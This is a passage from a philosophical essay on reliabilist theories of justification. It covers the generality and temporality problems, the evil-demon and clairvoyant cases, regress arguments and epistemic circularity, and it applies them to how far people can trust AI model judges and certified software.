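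Michael Bishop argues more broadly that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem. His reason is that people can defend a belief by reflecting that it came from a reliable process. That process belongs to many types, so they have to explain why the reliability of one type matters rather than that of another. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that some theories escape the problem.

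If Comesaña and Bishop are right, the generality problem is no reason to prefer evidentialism, but it remains unsolved. Bishop's version also affects people who have no theory of justification, because anyone who cites a judge's accuracy rate as a reason to accept its latest verdict has to explain why that rate applies to this verdict.

### The period a truth ratio covers

Even if we settle on a process type, we still have to decide what period to measure its reliability over. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, calls this the temporality problem. Storm forecasting became more accurate with better instruments, and it may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. We have to decide whether forecasts from a century ago, or forecasts that nobody has made yet, affect how reliable it is today.

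Frise considers five answers. Suppose forecasters make 100 forecasts in each of three eras, and 40, 90 and 30 of them, respectively, turn out true. Like Frise, we can call a process reliable if at least slightly more than half of its outputs are true.

| Forecasts that count | Reliable at the end of the second era? | Reliable at the end of the third? |
|---|---|---|
| Every running total, past and future | No, it was 40% after the first era | No |
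| All forecasts up to a chosen date, here the last one | Yes, 53% | Yes, 53% |
| A fixed period, here the second era | Yes, 90% | Yes, 90% |
| All forecasts to date | Yes, 65% | Yes, 53% |
| Forecasts from around the time, here the current era | Yes, 90% | No, 30% |

Frise argues that no choice of period works. He starts with the version of reliabilism on which a process's record in the actual world settles whether it justifies beliefs. We are confident that guesses are unjustified. If all past guesses count towards that record, it follows that most of them were false. But our distant ancestors may have guessed constantly and been mostly right, because their brains were using information they weren't conscious of. We can't rule this out just by thinking about justification, yet the theory seems to let us do so. If the future counts, we could similarly infer that most people will never spend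 their lives in machines that feed them false experiences.

He also objects that one belief can make too much difference. If a process is exactly at the threshold, one more true belief makes it reliable, and so justifies every belief it produces, including that one. If the period moves with time, a process near the threshold may switch between reliable and unreliable several times without anyone noticing. Both objections rely on a sharp threshold, so someone who thinks that justification comes in degrees can answer that a tiny change in the record makes only a tiny change in justification. That answer would not help with the inference about our ancestors. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* replies that the arguments either use premises nobody has to accept or repeat older disputes about reliabilism.

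*The Temporal Generality Problem* (Weatherson 2012) raises a separate problem about time. A single belief may be the end of several overlapping processes of different lengths, some more reliable than others. Suppose a program generates fifty solutions, has a judge score them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The process behind our belief in that solution could be a single call to the judge or the whole search. The two may have very different truth ratios, because the search will find a wrong solution that the judge mistakes for a correct one if the fifty include one.

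### The demon's victim

In one thought experiment, an evil demon gives someone experiences exactly like yours. She seems to see a maple near her house, but there is no maple and no house, and nearly all her other perceptual beliefs are false too. Perception is unreliable in her world, so her beliefs aren't justified under Goldman's base clause. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because she is as careful as you are and everything seems the same to her. Stewart Cohen and others raised this "new evil demon problem" in the 1980s as an objection to a theory of justification, adapting the demon Descartes used to question what we know.

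One reply is indexical, meaning that what we say depends on the situation from which we say it, as with "here". Ernest Sosa and Comesaña distinguish reliability relative to our world from reliability relative to the victim's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Comesaña gives the sentence "she is justified" two readings, one true relative to our world and the other false relative to hers. Those who call her justified have the first in mind. Goldman once made a related proposal, that a process's record in the actual world fixes its reliability in every world. Both proposals depend on perception being reliable in our world. If the demon is deceiving us too, perception is unreliable in our world as well, and the victim is unjustified on either reading.

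Another reply is to assess a process only in conditions that are normal for it, an option Beddor mentions when defining reliability. We don't call a kitchen thermometer unreliable because it fails in a furnace, and we need not call eyesight unreliable because it fails in a demon's world. But "normal" can't just mean "such that the process works", or every process would be reliable. It might mean the conditions in which the faculty developed. That definition supports counting a victim's beliefs as justified if the demon kidnapped her last week, but it offers little support if the demon created her last week or has always deceived her ancestors.

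Some philosophers accept that the victim is unjustified. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what she knows. The victim knows less than we do, so she has less evidence, however similar things seem to her. Defenders of this reply usually grant her beliefs some lesser merit, and can say that she has an excuse, like the nurse with the damaged thermometer. Lyons points out that the victim may still reason well from her false perceptions, in which case her inferences are at least conditionally reliable. Approved-list reliabilism offers another reply, which appeals to the processes we ordinarily trust.

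Something similar can happen to the developer who tested her judge on a thousand solutions. Suppose the judge did well, but the solutions all came from one model, and she now uses the judge on solutions from another model, whose mistakes are much more persuasive. On the indexical reply, the judge is reliable relative to the first model's solutions and unreliable relative to the second's. On the normal-conditions reply, it may still count as a reliable judge that she is using outside its proper range. And if she had no hint of the difference, she has an excellent excuse for trusting it. All three descriptions may be correct, but none of them makes the new solutions any better. She needs a figure for the judge's reliability on the solutions she is now accepting.

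### The 90/10 judge

Even when a judge is equally good at recognizing correct and incorrect outputs everywhere, its acceptances can mean very different things. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. If a share *s* of the outputs is correct, then the share of its acceptances that are right is

0.9*s* / (0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*))

The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs.

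| Correct outputs | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | Acceptances that are right | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | about 8% | 90% |

The judge is right in 90% of its verdicts in every row. In the last row, only one output in a hundred is correct, so most of the right verdicts are rejections. A judge that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time there, but it would be useless. For 90% of its acceptances to be right in that row, the judge would have to accept about one incorrect output in a thousand rather than one in ten.

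This is an instance of the generality problem. Suppose someone believes that a solution is correct because the judge accepted it, and only one solution in a hundred is correct. The type "believing the judge's verdicts" has a truth ratio of 90%, but the type "believing that a solution is correct because the judge accepted it" has a truth ratio of about 8%. The narrower type seems the better choice, since she knows which verdict the judge gave. Whichever type is right, she cannot decide whether to believe an acceptance from the 90% accuracy alone, because she also needs to know what share of the solutions is correct.

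The two rates can also differ between groups of outputs, because some mistakes are harder to spot. Training on the judge's scores changes which outputs the judge receives. Language can matter too. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an evaluation by Fu and Liu of five model judges in 25 languages. Agreement between the judges averaged about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lower in languages with little training data. When judges give opposite verdicts on the same output, at least one of them is wrong, though agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

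### What the judge is shown

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the material that a model judge received, and kept the judge, the scoring and nearly all of the prompt the same. In one example, a system was asked how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. The judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three separate runs when it received only the answer. When it also received the passages, it noticed that one of them stated a price per square foot.

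An "informed" judge receives the material that an output is supposed to respect, such as a source document, and a "blind" judge does not. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that human annotators had labelled as supported by a document or not. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The blind judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and the informed judges between 0.775 and 0.795. Even the best blind judge did far worse than the worst informed one, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

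Accuracy also varied with the kind of material. The next table gives one judge's balanced accuracy on two tasks, finding errors in news summaries and finding errors in answers to questions with a single correct answer. A reference answer is a correct answer or summary that someone else supplied.

| Extra material given to the judge | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
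| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

With the article alone, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When it was also given the reference summary, it wrongly flagged 70%. The experimenters suggest that it treated whatever was missing from the reference as an error, although a good summary can leave out facts that another good summary includes. In a separate test, giving the judge a source for a different question raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

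The judge had higher balanced accuracy with the article than without it, but it also let more errors through. Without the article, it flagged 93% of the false sentences in the summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged about 84% of the false sentences, so it missed roughly twice as many, but it accepted more than three times as many correct ones. Whether the judge is better with the article depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how many of the sentences are false.

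Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their work in response to a judge's complaints. The models had written 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, and the responses met 84% of these requirements. The figure was 70% after the models acted on complaints from a judge that saw only the responses, 87% after they were simply told to revise, and 88% after they acted on complaints from an informed judge. Few real judges see only the response. In a later test on 300 responses, the judge also saw the user's request without the specific requirements, and acting on its complaints still lowered the pass rate by 8 percentage points.

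These results warrant caution. The experimenters wrote down their predictions before most of the runs, but in a repository that outsiders could not check. Of the 81 predictions tested, 32 met the target the experimenters had set. Some of the other scores depended on a small model's judgment of whether a complaint matched a marked error, but the balanced accuracies for the 1,100 claims and the revision results did not. The source also helped little in some cases, raising balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents.

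Even so, the gap on the 1,100 claims is large enough that the process type has to include what the judge receives. One figure for a model "as a judge" makes little sense. If the model gives half its verdicts with the document and half without, its average will be around 0.68, which describes neither kind of verdict.

The choice of model still matters when the inputs are specified. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answer always provided. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, and asking them to reason less made no difference. But models with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. The share of a judge's errors that came from accepting wrong answers varied by up to 56 percentage points between models. A judge with average accuracy makes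 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts, so a difference that large would mean about 12 more wrong answers accepted and 12 fewer correct answers rejected. The 96.5% figure is probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took as ground truth the verdict on which at least 90% of their judge set-ups agreed. They settled only the other 47 by hand.

So the description should include the model and its inputs, and probably the prompt and the language as well. Beebe's rule would have us keep adding conditions until nothing further made a difference, but Dutant and Olsson showed that every process type would then be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A more practical rule for someone who relies on a judge is to include every difference she could find out about before accepting a verdict, such as whether the judge saw the source, and leave out those she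 could discover only by already knowing the right answer. This is sensible, but it won't satisfy a strict reliabilist, because it makes the relevant type depend partly on the believer's information, and Goldman had hoped to explain justification without mentioning evidence.

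## Whether a believer also needs reasons to trust the process

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he comes to believe that the US president is in New York. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he just finds that he has the belief, without any vision or voice. The belief is true, and Goldman's base clause counts it as justified because a reliable process produced it, but BonJour thinks it obviously isn't justified.

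BonJour's argument, which Beddor quotes at length, considers two possibilities. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason for that belief, so he can't use it to support his belief about the president. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the belief as a hunch. BonJour concludes that Norman is irrational in either case.

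Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case (1990) raises the same problem without the paranormal. A surgeon secretly implants a device in a patient's head, with an accurate thermometer and a small computer that turns the readings into thoughts. The patient later finds himself believing it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He is right, but he doesn't know why he believes it and never checks. Most people can't judge the temperature to half a degree, and he has no reason to think he can.

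Hauptli (2013) explains in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* that Norman is the last in a series of clairvoyants in BonJour's 1985 book. Samantha has good evidence that the president is not where she believes he is. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such powers. A reliabilist can say that this evidence defeats their beliefs. BonJour intends Norman to have no contrary evidence, so if Norman's belief is unjustified, it must be because he lacks something that justification requires.

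BonJour extends the example by supposing that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the attorney general is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of his two beliefs, BonJour says, he should choose the one about the attorney general. A reliabilist could agree, and say that the best bet depends on the odds Norman has reason to assign, while justification depends on how his beliefs arose. But then a belief could be fully justified and still be a poor basis for action, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to use the theory to decide which instruments or judges to rely on.

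### BonJour's argument against basic beliefs

Norman illustrates an argument that BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, had already directed at every theory that ends the regress with basic beliefs. Applied to Ana, who sees smoke above a ridge, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Ana's belief about the smoke is basic. Then some feature makes it basic, such as having come from good eyesight.
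2. The point of justification is to get us to the truth. So this feature must be a good reason to think that the belief is true, which means that beliefs with the feature are very likely to be true.
3. For the belief to be justified *for Ana*, she must have this reason herself. She must be justified in believing that her belief has the feature, and that beliefs with the feature are very likely to be true.
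4. She can't know both of these things by reflection alone, since together they imply that there is probably smoke above the ridge. At least one of them therefore depends on experience.
5. So the justification of her belief about the smoke depends on another empirical belief, and it isn't basic after all.

Goldman rejects step 3. BonJour calls this kind of reply an "ad hoc evasion", because the regress arose from the requirement that believers possess their reasons, and the externalist waives that requirement where it causes trouble. He compares this to ending a regress of causes by declaring that certain events don't need one. He grants that someone who knew Norman was reliable could use him like a thermometer, to find out where the president is, but that would justify the observer's belief, not Norman's.

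The charge of special pleading against Goldman seems unfair, because he waives the requirement everywhere, for Ana's inferences as well as her eyesight. BonJour says that waiving it everywhere would make every true belief justified, because some true premises would always support it. But Goldman also requires that a reliable process produced the belief, which rules out lucky guesses.

So the dispute depends on whether step 3 is true. BonJour defends it by arguing that being justified is essentially a matter of being epistemically responsible, and that it is irresponsible to accept a belief without a good reason to think it true. Hauptli quotes a reply from Robert Fogelin about proprioception, the sense of where our limbs are. Most people have never heard of it, and those who think there are only five senses hold a view that rules it out. They still know without looking that their legs are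 slightly apart, and nobody would call them irresponsible for believing it.

Fogelin's example shows that we don't need a theory of a faculty, or even a name for it, before we rely on it, but it may not show that we need no reasons at all. An adult has thousands of times felt that her legs were apart and then seen that they were, so she has plenty of evidence that the faculty is reliable, even if she has never thought about it. Norman has no such evidence. BonJour notes that if Norman's hunches felt distinctive, and he noticed that such hunches usually came true, he could infer from this that the next one was true. His belief would then be justified by BonJour's standard, but it would no longer be basic.

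### Fumerton's principle

Richard Fumerton makes a narrower demand that applies only to inference. His principle of inferential justification holds that a person who infers a conclusion from evidence is justified in believing it only if he is justified in believing both the evidence and that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. If an astrologer predicts a war from the positions of the planets, we may accept what he says about their positions but object that he has no reason to think they have anything to do with wars.

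Reliabilists can explain this example without the principle, since inferring wars from planets isn't conditionally reliable. To separate the two explanations, we need a reliable inference that the person has no reason to trust. Suppose a farmer's knee aches for the first time, and he at once infers that it will rain. Unknown to him, his knee responds to falling air pressure, and the inference would nearly always be right. Fumerton's principle implies that his belief is unjustified, while the recursive clause implies that it is justified. The farmer is much like Norman, except that he makes an inference, and people with firm views about one will probably have the same views about the other.

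Both demands restart the regress. In *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument'* (1998), Daniel Howard-Snyder gives the name "BonJour's Rule" to the requirement that one justifiably believe the premises of an argument that makes one's belief highly likely. Under this rule, Ana must justifiably believe that her belief about the smoke came from good eyesight. That second belief must also have some feature that makes it likely to be true, and she must justifiably believe that it has this feature. This third belief needs a fourth, and so on, with each belief about the one before it. Howard-Snyder concludes that, given what human minds are like, the rule leaves us with no justified beliefs.

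One might reply that Ana doesn't have to think all these thoughts, because we have countless beliefs we never put into words, such as that 7,412 is larger than 3. Howard-Snyder answers that being disposed to believe something if asked is different from already believing it. And even if we do have infinitely many beliefs, they aren't the justified beliefs about beliefs about beliefs that the rule requires.

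Fumerton's principle makes the regress branch. Each inferential belief requires two justified beliefs, one about the evidence and one about the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. If all of these are inferential too, the number doubles at each level and reaches 1,024 at the tenth, whereas the ordinary regress of reasons would add only one belief per level. Fumerton stops the branching by holding that we can be directly aware of some of these connections, so we don't have to infer them. His foundationalism is consistent with the principle because the principle applies only to beliefs that rest on inference.

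Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise shows how demands of this kind can lead to a regress. The tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept its conclusion until Achilles adds a further premise, that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise connecting the enlarged set to the conclusion. The usual moral is that at some point we have to *use* a good rule of inference instead of adding it as another premise. A defender of Fumerton can reply that Fumerton requires only awareness of the connection between premises and conclusion, not another premise. But if this awareness is a belief that needs justification, the tortoise can ask for a justification of that belief too.

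### Being justified and showing it

William Alston thought that higher-level demands often come from a confusion. In a 1985 paper, he distinguishes being justified in believing something from justifying the belief, which means giving reasons to show that it is justified. A four-year-old who sees her mother come through the door is justified in believing that her mother is home, if anyone is justified in believing anything, but she would do very badly if a sceptic asked her to defend the belief.

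The distinction is sound, but BonJour had already allowed for part of it. He says that people need not have rehearsed the argument for a belief or have it available in fully explicit form. But a child is unlikely to have even an implicit argument that her eyesight is reliable. BonJour could reply that her belief is unjustified, or that she grasps the argument very dimly, but neither reply is attractive.

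In *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, Alston concludes that BonJour's argument is not cogent. Ana may well need evidence about her eyesight before she can claim to be justified in believing that there is smoke, but it does not follow that she needs such evidence for that belief to be justified.

Alston's own theory is a compromise. It requires reliability and, like modest accessibilism, access to the ground of a belief, such as how the smoke looks to Ana. This may give the answer BonJour wants about Norman, who has no experience on which to base his belief, but only if a strong hunch doesn't count as a ground. If we give Norman a vivid inner picture of the president on Fifth Avenue, he appears to meet Alston's condition, yet many people will still think his belief is unjustified.

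### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann argued in 2006 that no awareness requirement can do what internalists want. He divided such requirements into weak ones, under which the believer must be aware of what justifies her belief, and strong ones, under which she must also regard it as relevant to whether the belief is appropriate.

If the requirement is weak, Norman can meet it by being aware of his hunch, without seeing any connection between the hunch and the truth. From his point of view, it would still be an accident if the belief were true. That was BonJour's original complaint, so a weak requirement gives up the reason for having one. If the requirement is strong, Norman must regard the hunch as a sign of truth, and presumably he must be justified in doing so, since an unjustified opinion about his hunches would not help him. But by the same requirement, he must also be aware of whatever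 justifies this opinion and regard that as relevant too, which leads to an infinite series of increasingly complicated beliefs.

Internalists have looked for a weaker requirement. It might be enough that the ground *seems* to the believer to support her belief, since a seeming isn't a belief and may not need justification. This stops the regress, but it is doubtful that it would help Norman. If it also seemed to him, for no reason he could name, that his hunches were trustworthy, he would have two unexplained convictions instead of one. Someone who thought he was irrational before will probably not think the second conviction makes him rational.

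Adding levels of belief about one's own reliability may not help, even if someone can manage it. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, Ernest Sosa imagines demons who choose a man's beliefs by throwing dice. By chance, the beliefs fit together perfectly. They include beliefs about which faculties produced his other beliefs and why those faculties are reliable, then beliefs about those beliefs, and so on for more levels than any human would reach. But the man believes he is looking at a black lump of coal while his visual experience is of a white snowball. Something is clearly wrong with him, even though he has all these beliefs about his own reliability. Sosa concludes that we need a better account of what it is for a person's beliefs to be in good order from the inside.

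### Approved lists and primal systems

These arguments count against BonJour's general demand, but they don't make Norman's belief seem any more justified. A reliabilist still has to accept that it is justified or explain why it isn't without bringing back the regress.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have contrary evidence. If Norman had such a power, he would probably have noticed by now that he kept having inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. His failure to notice this suggests that he has no such power, and so defeats his belief. Beddor tests the idea with a baby who has the same clairvoyance and comes to believe through it that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has not lived long enough for the lack of evidence to mean anything, and Beddor is inclined to call his belief justified. I suspect many readers will be less sure about the baby than about the adult.

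Approved-list reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1992, explains how people attribute justification rather than what justification is. On this account, we form opinions about which processes are reliable in the world we know, and keep mental lists of good and bad ones. We then judge a belief by checking whether its source is on a list or resembles something that is. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people regard as bogus, so we call Norman's belief unjustified even though his power works in the story. The account also explains why we call the demon's victim justified, since she uses her eyes and vision is on the good list.

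This may well be how people judge such cases, but it weakens BonJour's example more than it answers his question. If we condemn Norman out of habit, our reaction is poor evidence about whether his belief is justified. Truetemp is also harder to classify, because nobody's list includes brain implants, and we have to guess that people class his belief as a hunch. A community with a mistaken list, one that trusted astrologers and distrusted microscopes, would attribute justification accordingly, and a theory of how people attribute justification can't by itself show that the community was wrong.

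Jack Lyons instead adds a condition to reliabilism. For him, a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a *primal system* as well as a reliable process. A primal system is a cognitive system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and whose outputs don't result from reasoning the person can introspect. Eyesight is a primal system, but Truetemp's implant isn't, because he neither learned to use it nor was born with a tendency to develop it. Lyons thinks BonJour's story leads us to imagine Norman's power as a similar accident, perhaps the result of radioactive waste.

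To support this, Lyons describes Nyrmoon, who belongs to an alien species for whom clairvoyance is an ordinary sense that evolved like any other. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether it is reliable, but his clairvoyant beliefs seem justified. Beddor replies with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the sense but acquired an even better version from radioactive waste an hour later. Lyons's condition implies that her beliefs are unjustified, but Beddor thinks they are as good as Nyrmoon's. He also notes that we naturally assume Nyrmoon has used his clairvoyance before and knows that others have it. Once we stipulate that he has no such evidence, it is much less obvious that he is justified.

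Whether or not Lyons is right to require a primal system, his requirement doesn't restart the regress, because a person's faculties can have the right history without her knowing anything about it. For the same reason, it won't satisfy someone who thinks Norman's fault is that he can't give any reason for his belief. It also does little to help someone who uses an instrument or a model as a judge, because it applies only to beliefs that don't rest on inference, and she infers that an answer is correct from the judge's verdict.

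### Infinitism

Peter Klein accepts the regress, while the views discussed so far try to stop it or treat it as a disaster. He starts from two principles: a reason must not depend on the claim it supports, and a further reason must be available for every reason one gives. The first principle rules out circular reasoning and the second rules out stopping at a final reason, so if both are true, only an infinite series of different reasons can justify a belief.

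In 1978 BonJour quickly dismissed the idea of an infinite regress of reasons, partly because it seemed to require that ordinary people have infinitely many beliefs. Klein replies that the reasons need only be *available*. Somebody who can add has an answer available for any two numbers, though she has worked out only a few of the sums. A believer needs to give only as many reasons as the situation calls for, and each one adds to her justification. Her justification is always provisional, since she could give more reasons, but Klein thinks all justification is provisional.

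Critics doubt that the comparison with addition works. A single rule covers adding numbers, but no obvious rule produces new reasons for believing that there is smoke above a ridge, and the later reasons might be too complicated for a person to understand. A second objection is that endless series are too easy to construct. Someone could say that there is at least one dragon because there are at least two, at least two because there are at least three, and so on. Each claim follows from the next and none repeats, but nobody has a reason to believe in dragons. Klein agrees that a series must meet further conditions before its members count as reasons. A foundationalist will say that these conditions justify the belief and that the length of the series adds nothing.

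### A regress of probabilities

Each claim in the dragon series entails the previous one. Atkinson and Peijnenburg study series in which each claim only makes the previous one more probable, and find that these series behave quite differently.

Suppose a judge is sound with probability 0.9 if the checker that approved it is sound, and with probability 0.2 if that checker is not. The same holds for this checker and the one that approved it, and so on without end. Let P(n) be the probability that the verifier n links up the chain is sound, so that P(0) is the probability for the judge. Then:

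P(n) = 0.9 × P(n + 1) + 0.2 × (1 − P(n + 1)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(n + 1)

To find P(0), we substitute the formula for P(1), then the formula for P(2), and continue:

P(0) = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7² + … + 0.2 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.7ⁿ × P(n)

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the sum of the others approaches 0.2 / (1 − 0.7), which is 2/3. So the judge has a definite probability of being sound, even though the chain has no first checker. The table shows how little a distant link affects that probability.

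| Position of the link | P(0) if that link is certainly unsound | P(0) if it is certainly sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 34.0% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| 20 | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Learning everything about the tenth checker would change the judge's probability by at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percentage points. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". It answers an argument by C. I. Lewis, who thought that a claim resting on an endless series of merely probable claims would have no probability left. Lewis was in effect multiplying 0.9 by itself forever. Hans Reichenbach pointed out that Lewis had left out the chance that a claim is true even if the reason for it is false, which is 0.2 here.

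The foundation's influence fades because the links are weak. The difference between 0.9 and 0.2 measures how much each verifier's soundness depends on the next one's. The larger this difference, the further back the chain carries support and the more its starting point matters. If the figures were 1 and 0, the influence wouldn't fade at all, and the judge would be exactly as likely to be sound as the most distant checker. If both were 0.9, the first checker's soundness would make no difference to the judge's, but then its approval would be no reason to trust the judge.

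The result therefore depends on the two conditional probabilities, so it matters where they come from. If a verifier approved by an unsound checker had a 5% chance of being sound, instead of 20%, the judge's probability of being sound would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Estimating that figure means collecting verifiers that unsound checkers approved and counting how many are sound, which requires a test of soundness that doesn't depend on the chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that we can often learn conditional probabilities from experiments, and that these probabilities may have their own chains of support, which can also converge. But an experiment is another verifier, and if each probability has its own chain, the regress branches as Fumerton's did.

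How serious this is depends on how we use the figure of 2/3. If the conditional probabilities are facts about how checkers behave, the judge is sound with probability 2/3 whether or not anyone knows it, and an externalist needs nothing more. But anyone who cites the figure as a reason to trust the judge must be justified in believing the conditional probabilities, and the mathematics can't provide that justification. The mathematics does refute the claim that an endless chain can't yield a definite probability above zero.

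### Trusting opaque computation

People who rely on complex software meet this dispute in practice. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. Nobody could check every step of a large simulation, so if we had to do so before believing the result, we could believe very little. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) proposed *computational reliabilism*, on which a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, even if nobody can follow the computation. They developed the theory for computer simulations, and Durán later extended it to machine learning.

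So far this is Goldman's theory applied to computers. But Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, explain that Durán and Formanek also expect people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether its results fit the world.
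- **Robustness analysis.** This tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions.
- **Past use.** A record of successes and failures shows how similar systems have performed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists can judge whether the methods suit the problem.

None of these requires anyone to follow the whole computation. But each is evidence from another source, whose reliability one can also question. Durán and Formanek therefore ask for more than Goldman did, and they face the regress of verifiers that his base clause avoids.

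Schmidt and Blatt accept the demand for reasons because they think the theory should guide people who have to decide what to trust. Their example is a rescue robot that a police officer steers through a possible bomb laboratory. The robot recognizes doors, measures radiation and draws a map of what it finds. Hundreds of developers may have written parts of its software, and the officer can't examine their work.

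The first objection is that the reliability of the computer isn't the reliability that matters. The officer's belief results from both the robot's output and how she interprets it. Suppose the screen shows "door, 100%" on a hundred occasions, and the robot is right on 90 of them. A novice who believes it every time is right 90% of the time. A trained officer knows that the robot mislabels tall cabinets as doors in poor light, so she suspends judgement on 12 occasions, including 8 of the 10 mistakes. She is right in 86 of the remaining 88 cases, or about 98%. The same software is therefore part of two processes with different truth ratios, although the officer ends up with four fewer true beliefs than the novice.

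Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the threshold for reliability should rise with the moral stakes. A truth ratio high enough for a robot that sorts parcels may be too low for one that tells an officer which rooms are safe. Many philosophers disagree, saying that high stakes affect how much evidence we need before acting, but not whether a belief is justified. The officer should ask for more evidence on either view. The choice matters more for Goldman's project, because a threshold that depends on moral stakes brings a moral judgement into a theory meant to explain justification without relying on other norms.

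Their main addition is a division of labour in which the officer, who needs reasons to trust the robot, can get them from a certifier, an institution that tests such systems against recognized standards. Certifiers in turn need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document in which the developers describe the main components, how these interact, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. So the theory still requires some transparency. Certifiers must also examine the officer's training, since her understanding of the robot is part of the process. She has to know, for instance, that the map is designed for radiation from solid objects and may mislead her in a contaminated laboratory.

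This proposal is sensible, but Schmidt and Blatt support it with argument and examples and don't test whether certification makes people's beliefs more accurate. It also departs from BonJour's requirement that each believer possess the reasons for her belief. The officer has a certificate, the certifier has test results, and the developers know why the software works, but no one has the whole argument. The officer's own reason is that a competent institution approved the robot, which raises the question of what makes the institution trustworthy.

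Schmidt and Blatt answer that expert communities constantly scrutinize certifiers, and that free speech allows critics to expose misconduct. This scrutiny can catch a careless or corrupt certifier, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the critics share. If the developers, the certifier and the outside experts have all tested the robot only with solid sources of radiation, they may all approve a map that fails when the radiation is airborne.

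## Whether a source can establish its own reliability

Anyone who tests the police robot, certifies it or criticizes the certifier must at some point read a dial or look at a map. They all rely on their senses, and it is hard to see how they could check their senses without using them. Philosophers call an argument *epistemically circular* if it supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The source may be a faculty, such as sight or memory, or an instrument, such as a petrol gauge. Some philosophers think such arguments can justify their conclusions, and others think they never do.

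### Alston's track-record argument

The simplest way to argue that a source is reliable is to count how often it produces true beliefs. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines a large and careful sample of beliefs that people formed using their senses. Each premise of the argument is that someone formed a particular belief and that it was true. For example, one premise might be that Sam looked out of the kitchen window on Monday and came to believe that there was a goldfinch outside, and that there was one. If 97% of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true, we conclude that sense perception is reliable.

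Checking whether there was a goldfinch also relies on perception. We can look for ourselves or ask someone else who looked. We can set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston imagines an ecology so advanced that we could infer the bird's presence, as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence before anyone had seen it. The ecologists would still need observations to build their theory and more observations to apply it to Sam's garden. Less direct arguments have the same problem. Perception helps us predict and control events, which suggests that it is accurate, but we find out whether a prediction came true by looking.

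Sam's argument is circular because human beings can accept its premises only by trusting their senses. A creature with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same argument without circularity. The argument is not *logically* circular, because its premises are only about goldfinches and beliefs about goldfinches and do not include its conclusion. A logically circular argument is useless, since anyone entitled to its premises already has the conclusion.

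Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from it. A petrol gauge is not basic, because one can check it by dipping a stick in the tank. Alston thinks that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are probably all basic, but he does not claim to have proved this. An argument that used no observations, like the one Descartes attempted, might still show that perception is reliable.

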